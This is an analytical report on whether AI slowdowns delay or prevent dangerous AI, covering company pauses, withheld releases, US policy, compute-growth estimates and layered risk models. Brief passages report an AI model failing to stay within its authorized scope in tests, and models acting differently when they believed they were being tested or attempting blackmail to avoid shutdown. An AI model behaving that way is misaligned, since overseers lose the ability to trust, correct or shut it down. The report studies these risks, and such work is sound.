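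Anthropic also announced an experiment that might matter more. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule while AI increasingly automates AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

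Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. But the post does find some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned a postponement of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

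Anthropic's rivals did not all slow down with it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary and not a strong source. Google had presumably trained those models earlier, so their release shows that it was still competing for customers but is weak evidence about its later training. OpenAI had resumed training a month before Anthropic's delay was due to begin.

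### Releases that companies held back

In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. Shelving it was a real sacrifice for a company that was losing money and needed new customers. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to customers before the end of November. It had withheld one model because of a known fault, but had not limited how capable the next one could be.

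Tech Trenches recounts that Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of its several-month lead. In November Anthropic put the general release of some newer models on hold until it could detect misuse better, but it still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

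Withholding a model from release protects the public from its misuse, but the developer can still build a better one and use the withheld model to help. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore distinguishes release delays from limits on what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. If the danger is that an AI system escapes control inside the company that made it, delaying its release provides little protection.

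Delaying a release can slow rivals. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, which weakens the common argument that any American restraint would hand the lead to China. But the estimate concerns a policy that nobody has tried, and Chinese companies might respond by doing more research of their own.

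### Promises, talks and laws

Company staff asked for a way to slow down before their employers did. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which suggests that many people inside the race understand it much as the theorists do.

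*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace, and that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states might develop it first, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position is thus closer to a slowdown than to the ban that a cultural plateau requires.

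On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which society could raise as safety improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they also complained that OpenAI's September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

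They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became more dangerous.

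The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord. Amodei writes that it also supports embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

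Trump has refused to go further. In November he said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He and President Xi Jinping of China agreed at a meeting that month that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put the agreement in writing. In September their governments had also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. These agreements are useful steps towards the trust that mutual restraint may require, but none limits what either country may build.

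State laws are binding, but they mainly require transparency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither limits how capable a model can be. Both were passed before the incidents of summer 2026, so they are not evidence that those warnings worked. Mowshowitz thinks companies can satisfy such rules on paper. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one that it takes more seriously.

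Amodei has asked Congress to let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. His proposals would also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Congress might be more receptive after the Democrats' victory in November, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. By early December, however, no federal law gave an agency the power to stop a training run.

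### What would show that restraint binds

A pause is the strongest evidence of restraint when it continues despite hurting the company's business. In January 2027, Anthropic will decide whether to begin pretraining. Postponing the run again while OpenAI and Google were releasing stronger models would be much better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks of the pause. Starting in January would prove little either way, since Anthropic might have met its own standard. Outsiders could tell whether it had only if the company published the standard in advance and let embedded evaluators check the result.

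A law would restrain a developer if an agency blocked a training run that the developer wanted to continue, and the developer complied rather than moving the work abroad. The law would also have to apply to the developer's rivals. An agreement between the United States and China would need a way to check compliance, such as inspecting data centres or recording where advanced chips go.

The clearest sign of a cultural plateau would be capability levelling off at a limit that developers and governments had agreed on beforehand. Capability could also level off because money ran out or methods stalled, so the agreement alone would not establish the cause. But if developers had spare chips and willing investors, small experiments still showed that larger models would be more capable, and nobody trained those models for several years, deliberate restraint would be the most likely explanation.

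## Whether a slowdown prevents dangerous AI or delays it

A slowdown delays dangerous AI, rather than preventing it, if somebody eventually builds it. If investors pulled out of AI, progress would probably continue more slowly, because chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding better methods. The length of the delay depends on how much of AI's progress has come from rising budgets.

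### Where growth in effective compute comes from

Effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic progress, has three sources of growth. Developers spend more on training, each dollar buys more computing, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. The yearly growth factors multiply:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in chip performance per dollar × algorithmic progress.

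Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year. The product of these rates is 5.2×, close to the 5× annual growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI gives 90% ranges of 4–6× for training compute and, in *Chip performance per dollar*, 1.36–1.66× for chips.

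Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually infer it from how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to many benchmarks, then checks the result against particular models that matched an earlier capability with less compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how fast METR's time horizons would have grown from extra compute alone and attribute the rest of the growth to better algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho compares the published estimates and adds his own guess.

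| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho, of models from 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across families of models) |
| Ho's own guess in 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and because the statistical methods rest on doubtful assumptions. Ho's 2024 study, for instance, assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. A critic showed that correcting this might reduce the estimate several-fold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but he thinks several-fold progress each year is likely, since different methods support this.

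MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It found that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Some of that fall may come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Distillation helps developers catch up, but it doesn't produce a model beyond the frontier. Estimates of catch-up are therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve without more compute.

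If algorithms improve 3× a year, then on a logarithmic scale rising spending accounts for about 45% of the growth in effective compute, algorithms for 40% and better chips for 15%. If algorithms improve 10× a year, spending accounts for less than a third. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that compute and software have each contributed half of recent progress, a split between these two cases.

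### How long a thousandfold rise would take

A thousandfold rise in effective compute is a useful test because developers recently made an advance of about that size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a relation in which a thousandfold rise in compute adds about 45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The best score on the index rose by 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

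If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a thousandfold rise takes ln(1,000)/ln(g) years. The table applies this to four cases.

| Case | Training compute | Algorithms | Years for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | 5× | 3× | 2.6 |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 3× | 3.4 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.35× | 3× | 4.9 |
| Spending stays flat and algorithmic progress slows | 1.35× | 1.5× | 9.8 |

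With flat spending, training compute grows only because chips improve. The table uses 1.35× a year, just below Epoch AI's range, because a slump in AI would probably slow chip progress too. At the recent rate of 1.49×, the last two cases would take 4.6 and 8.6 years. Algorithmic progress makes a bigger difference. If it stayed at Ho's 10× a year, a thousandfold rise would take 2.7 years even with flat spending.

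A single budget cut matters less than an end to budget growth. If developers halved their spending and then kept it flat, they would need about one extra year in the slowest case to make up the loss. A 90% cut would delay them by a little over three years. If spending stopped growing and algorithmic progress also slowed, the delay would be more than seven years.

### Why algorithmic progress would probably slow too

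A developer whose budget stopped growing could not keep expanding its research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments and other preparatory work used the rest. A company short of money would probably cut its experiments and its staff.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute in a less obvious way. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without some of the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations saved little compute, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

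The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ in these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it would have been 352-fold in the large training runs of 2023. They add a 3.7-fold gain from a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. These two innovations account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, again measured in logarithms.

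On this view, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from two old ones, whose benefits grew with the size of training runs. Those benefits would stop growing if training runs stopped growing. Researchers would also find it harder to discover the next such idea, because a method that works very well in a large run may look mediocre in a small one. Josephson likewise reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test.

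This evidence is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to runs more than ten thousand times larger. They didn't study recent reinforcement learning, and they relied on rough estimates from other work for the effect of better training data. Ho thinks better data explains a large part of software progress. He observes that in the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if gains come mainly from scale.

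Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what dependence on scale could mean. The usual assumption is that capability C equals algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T. In the extreme model,

C = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100, because there is too little compute to exploit the better algorithms. If T also rises to 1,000, C rises to a million. A permanent freeze on compute would then cap capability, even if researchers kept having good ideas.

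Cunningham and colleagues also explain why the freeze might not work that way. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected more compute each year. If they expected compute to stay scarce, they would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues built a model to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay the growth of METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI systems can complete with a given reliability. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and that ideas may get harder to find. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute, then

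dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where β and λ are positive constants. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Training compute and experimental compute usually grow together, so if developers halve the growth rate of their compute, the growth rate of algorithms halves as well. Time horizons, which depend on both, then take twice as long to double.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same methods. Horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and this relationship explained 91% of the variation within the families. The slope was a little shallower for the largest models.

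Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 plans, under which growth in its compute would slow from about 2028. AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because developers reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins. The delays also grew when the researchers allowed for the flattening they saw in the largest models. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, for example, the delay rose from two years to seven.

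Their model suggests that flat spending would slow progress even more than the slowest case in the table. On a log scale, growth of 1.35× a year is less than a fifth as fast as growth of 5×. A seven-month doubling time for horizons would become about three years, algorithmic progress would fall to about 1.2× a year, and a thousandfold rise would take nearly 14 years. Even if E stopped growing altogether, A would keep rising without limit, though by a smaller percentage each year.

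The forecast dates already look too late, because horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than the seven-month rate that Whitfill and colleagues used. That acceleration also counts against the claim that horizons simply follow compute, since Epoch AI finds no matching acceleration in training compute. However, Whitfill and colleagues' model uses total research compute, which may have grown faster than training compute. The model also assumes that compute, rather than labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it rules out the possibility that AI systems could speed up research enough to make up for slower growth in compute.

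### What would survive a funding crash

After a crash, somebody would still own the AI chips. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of its top speed for 100 days, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest training run it lists. The electricity would cost roughly $150 million at $60 a megawatt-hour. Someone who bought such a data centre cheaply from a bankrupt owner could carry out a larger training run than Grok 4's without buying more chips.

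Published methods would survive too, but frontier developers keep many of their best methods secret. Some former employees would take that knowledge to universities or to companies that could still pay them, while others would leave the field. Research continued through both AI winters, so a crash would be unlikely to destroy the field's knowledge. But a new team might need a year or two to recover what an old one knew.

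Open-weight models would be the hardest AI systems to lose in a crash, because anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The lag may be somewhat longer in 2026, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six to seven months. On either estimate, a crash would leave the public with models less than a year behind the frontier. Developers with little money could adapt these models, but few could afford to train their successors.

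A crash would therefore do much more to stop further AI progress than to reverse past progress. Leftover chips and models might be enough to build dangerous AI if little more progress is needed, but not if it takes several more thousandfold increases in effective compute.

### The compute overhang

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they think it would create a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity that allows a sudden advance once methods improve or restrictions end. Suppose governments freeze the size of the largest training run for five years, while chip performance per dollar improves by 1.35× a year and algorithms by 3×. When the freeze ends, a developer with the same budget can use about 1,100 times as much effective compute as before. An advance that would otherwise have come in steps, over two and a half years or more, could then arrive in a single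 training run.

When a freeze ends, compute and research effort could increase all at once, and the sudden advance that follows could be more dangerous than a gradual one. Shah and colleagues count on gradual progress, which would let developers find faults in their safety measures while the systems are still manageable.

The size of the overhang depends on what people do during the freeze. If large training runs were illegal, developers would buy fewer chips, and chipmakers would have less money to improve them. Researchers would also have fewer chances to test ideas at scale. If algorithms improved by only 1.5× a year, the five-year freeze would leave a 34-fold overhang instead of a 1,100-fold one. However, Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones. If researchers accumulated several such untested ideas,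 the results of the first large run after a freeze could be unusually hard to predict.

A freeze delays progress even if it creates a large overhang. Without the freeze, five years of growth at 15× a year would have raised effective compute about 760,000-fold, and even after the jump when the freeze ends, effective compute would be far below that level. Governments could also reduce the jump by raising the limit in stages. The overhang argument is therefore a good objection to a pause that ends abruptly, but a weaker one to a pause that ends gradually or never ends.

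A funding crash would probably create a smaller overhang than a ban. Nobody would have to leave cheap chips idle, so anyone with a promising idea could try it as soon as they could pay for the electricity and staff. But an overhang can build up without a slowdown. Companies now own huge numbers of chips that run models for customers. If one of them found a much better way to train AI, it could move many of its chips to training within weeks, then use them to run copies of the new system.

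### Whether AI could replace the lost research

If AI systems did AI research well enough, a developer might not need ever more researchers and chips. Better AI would help build still better AI, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even though human labour and compute have stopped growing.

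Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

1. **The return to research**, or how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
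2. **The response of research effort to AI capability**, which nobody has measured well.
3. **The response of AI capability to better algorithms**, which is about 6.5 on the scale they use.

The second elasticity would therefore have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% per point. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model, its technical staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have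 made staff more than nine times as productive.

Below the threshold, AI makes other research effort more productive but can't replace it. At 9% a point, an improvement in algorithms leads to a series of further improvements, each a little over half as large as the one before. The series fades out, and the total, including the first improvement, is about 2.3 times the first. The same multiplier would apply to losses in a crash, because a developer that cut its research would also lose the further gains that the research would have led to.

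The 15% threshold is very uncertain. If algorithms improve 10× a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for acceleration to have begun already. Ho recognises that faster software progress makes an explosion more likely, but he thinks dependence on training compute makes one less likely. He leans towards expecting no explosion, and puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at about 15%.

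*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* gives a closely related condition for acceleration, which it treats as starting at a tipping point when AI's contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, whatever the AI's level of intelligence. It adds that current tests do not show how an improvement in AI's research ability affects later AI development.

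The companies' own figures suggest that AI's contribution is growing quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reported that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models it released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. But OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses its agents, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

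Outside evidence is more modest. Technical workers who answered a METR survey in 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though people can misjudge their own productivity. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a more objective measure, based on the code for OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. This is good evidence that AI helps people write software, but it doesn't show that AI can find new ways to train models.

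In a July 2026 study also led by Cunningham, METR tested something closer to that ability by having AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The study covered only one task and one generation of agents, but it suggests that a developer couldn't replace its lost researchers just by running more agents.

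AI might also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training has two necessary stages with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and the resources they use add up, so that overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both are 10, A is 5. If AI raises A₂ to 1,000 while A₁ stays at 10, A rises only to 9.9. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce growth spurts that end when the stage AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck. AI could also become much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimising code, without becoming much better at strategy or persuasion.

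The timing of a crash would therefore matter a lot. If it came while AI progress still needed growing numbers of researchers and chips, feedback would shorten the delay only a little. If it came after AI had passed the threshold, a developer might keep making progress with the chips it already had. The developer would still have to pay for electricity and choose whether to use its chips for research or to earn money from customers.

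### How long each obstacle would hold

A funding crash would probably last for years, or at most a few decades, because the longer it lasted, the less an investor would need to spend on the next advance. Suppose reaching a certain capability costs $1 billion at the start of the crash. If chips improve by 1.35× a year and algorithms by 1.5×, reaching it would cost about $30 million after five years and $1 million after ten. A crash could last much longer if the next useful capability cost trillions of dollars, or if customers had no use for it.

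A ban would last only as long as governments enforced it, and falling costs would make enforcement harder. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but they would struggle to find a million-dollar project in an ordinary office building. Governments could slow the fall in costs by restricting research and chip production as well as large training runs. If they kept improvements in chips and algorithms to 10% a year each, the cost of a forbidden capability would take about 36 years to fall a thousandfold. That would require far more intrusive rules than a limit on large training runs, and there is no precedent for maintaining such rules on a technology in strong commercial and military demand.

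An in-principle barrier would hold forever without enforcement. It is the only one of the three that would guarantee prevention, provided it lay below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, but it also has the weakest evidence. A practical barrier, such as a method that has stopped improving, would last until someone found a better method. That could take a month or a century, and would probably happen sooner if many researchers were still looking.

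A crash or a ban could still help prevent a catastrophe if people used the time to negotiate a lasting treaty or learn how to build powerful AI safely. Ten years might be long enough for either. But the treaty or the safety research would then have prevented the catastrophe, which the delay alone would only have postponed.

### Measurements that would tell delay from prevention

The most useful measurement would be the cost, tracked each year, of reproducing a fixed capability, such as GPT-5's scores on tests its developers hadn't trained it for. If this cost kept falling after investment dropped, the slowdown would be a delay. If it stopped falling for many years while well-equipped researchers kept trying to reduce it, existing methods would be near a limit. Researchers would also have to check whether developers could still create new capabilities, since they can get better at copying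 old ones without doing so.

Researchers could learn how much algorithmic improvement depends on scale by repeating the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues with much larger models and more recent methods. If algorithms kept improving at a fixed amount of compute, flat budgets would delay dangerous AI by less time than the slowest forecasts suggest. If nearly all the gains disappeared when training runs stopped growing, a lasting limit on compute would come much closer to preventing dangerous AI.

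Some of the necessary data is available only from AI developers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. An experiment could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also urges governments to find out how far frontier developers have automated their research. If each gain in AI capability began to raise research productivity by clearly more than the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a later loss of funding would delay dangerous AI by much less.

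## How the estimated risk changes when an assumption fails

A funding crash would probably only delay dangerous AI, while an in-principle barrier could prevent it, so they should lower risk estimates by different amounts. The size of the change also depends on how harmful a person expects powerful AI to be and how far ahead they look. These effects are easy to calculate with two models. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each of humanity's protections fails, and Carlsmith multiplies the chances that each step towards catastrophe happens.

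### Four layers of protection

Cappelen and colleagues treat their four ways of surviving as layers of protection. After the technical and cultural plateaus come alignment (powerful AI systems have harmless goals) and oversight (people can detect and disable the dangerous ones). This is a Swiss cheese model, a term from accident prevention. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, and a disaster happens only if it gets through all of them. The probability of doom is

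P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄,

where f₁ is the probability that there is no technical plateau, f₂ is the probability that there is no cultural plateau if there is no technical one, f₃ is the probability that alignment fails if there is neither plateau, and f₄ is the probability that oversight fails if everything else has failed.

The table gives results for five imaginary people. The middle columns show how likely each person thinks a layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed.

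| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Multiplication turns moderate disagreements into enormous ones. The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and ends up with a chance of doom 6,561 times smaller. Uncertainty about the layers has a similar effect. Someone who puts every layer somewhere between 5% and 25% gets a chance of doom between about 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give the lower figure as 24%, which seems to be a slip.)

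Cappelen and colleagues think that every layer faces serious challenges, so the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and the chance of doom is at least 5%. They calculate that an 80% chance of survival through a plateau still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge. Anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5% must then think that alignment or oversight is more than 75% likely to succeed, because 20% × 25% is 5%.

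They say that this forces optimists to hold quite strong views about individual layers. But 75% is the chance that at least one of alignment and oversight works, which a person reaches by giving each a 50% chance. The calculation is good evidence that a probable plateau doesn't make the risk negligible, but weaker evidence that optimists are overconfident.

The no-barrier assumption fails if there is a technical plateau, and the incentive assumption fails if there is a cultural plateau. The model has no separate layer for the investment assumption, but it covers a few thousand years, and an investment slump would probably end long before then.

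The less likely someone thinks a technical plateau is, the stronger the evidence of a barrier they need to halve their estimated chance of doom. The moderate optimist has to raise the chance of a plateau from 50% to 75%. The alignment fan has to raise it from 10% to 55%, which would take much stronger evidence.

### Objections to the model

The four layers may not include every way to survive. In a commentary on the model, Dung describes "multipolar" futures with many superhuman AI systems. Some or all of them might have goals that conflict with human ones, and people might have lost control of them, but each would stop the others from taking over. He compares this to how humanity has so far survived its own members, because no individual is able to destroy it and large groups find it hard to coordinate. An estimate that leaves out such futures will be too high, so Dung regards the model's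 result as an upper bound.

A fifth layer could cover all the ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, but nobody knows how likely it would be to work. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows that if this layer has a 50% chance of working, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance, the result is 0.39%. Grossi's conclusion that people probably can't give any definite number or range for the risk goes too far, because an extra way of surviving can only reduce the chance that everything fails. If the estimates for the original four layers are right, their product is still an upper bound.

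In their replies of December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their model gives an upper bound but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare using the model to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter may have missed another reason the friend might stay away, but probably not an important one. The comparison is rather generous to the model, because people have seen many friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation deal with superhuman AI.

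They are willing to add multipolar futures as a fifth layer, but aren't sure how much protection these would offer. Suppose, for illustration, that each superintelligent system has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned half might secure half the world's resources and keep humanity alive. But the systems might fight instead, or the unaligned ones might be more capable because their developers gave up nothing for safety.

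Grossi also argues that the layers overlap. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the layers gives each a 50% chance of working, but half of oversight's chance depends on aligned AI. If alignment fails, oversight has only a 25% chance of working, and the chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. This is 50% higher than the 6.25% for independent layers, though Grossi gives the increase as roughly 33%. If a third of oversight's chance depends on aligned AI and another third on methods that amount to a ban, the chance of doom is 10.4%.

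The overlap is real, but these figures depend on how Grossi divides up the methods of oversight. Someone who listed nine equally likely methods, only one of which needed aligned AI, would estimate the risk at about 6.9%. The formula is still valid, because f₄ is already the chance that oversight fails after alignment has failed. Grossi's example shows why anyone setting f₄ to 50% should consider that condition first.

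A harder problem is that trying to use one layer can weaken another. Grossi imagines an accident that leads governments to attempt a ban. Funding for AI research runs out, but powerful AI eventually emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people know less about how to control it than if research had continued. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents may have cut off research that would have produced safer reactors.

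The model can represent this if its user calculates the risk separately for each policy, as Cappelen and colleagues recommend for practical decisions. Suppose that, on the alignment fan's figures, a campaign for a ban would raise the chance of a cultural plateau from 20% to 30%, but lower the chance that oversight works if the ban failed from 40% to 30%. The chance of doom would rise slightly, from 21.6% to 22.1%. Campaigning for a ban could therefore increase the overall risk even if it made a ban more likely.

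Svarc's *Defending Alignment* instead challenges the estimates for alignment. He argues that AI systems could have goals that conflict with human ones without destroying humanity, just as countries have conflicting goals and usually coexist. Power is useful for almost any goal, but we can't infer from that how much power a system would seek or what it would give up to get it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in strength, while people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They also cite experiments in which AI models behaved differently when they believed they were being tested, or attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

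Svarc's objection is about whether powerful AI would cause harm, not whether anyone builds it, but it can change the final figure just as much. If the alignment fan's confidence in alignment rose from 50% to 90%, their estimated chance of doom would fall from 21.6% to 4.3%. To get the same drop by changing the probability of a technical plateau, they would have to raise it from 10% to 82%.

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid automation could make a ban more likely by causing social unrest. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this. They note that the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and the best example they can find of a lasting ban is New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol. Unrest in one country would also do little to change policy in another. The more a society depends on AI, the harder it would be to remove.

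### When safeguards fail together

Suppose there are two kinds of world, each equally likely to be the real one. In the favourable kind, each of two safeguards works 90% of the time. In the unfavourable kind, each works only 10% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should expect each safeguard to work 50% of the time. They might then multiply 50% by 50% and conclude that both will fail 25% of the time. The right calculation is

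½ × (10% × 10%) + ½ × (90% × 90%) = 41%.

If one safeguard has failed, the world is probably unfavourable, so the other has an 82% chance of failing rather than 50%. The chance that both fail is therefore 50% times 82%, or 41%. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives only 25% because it treats the two failures as independent.

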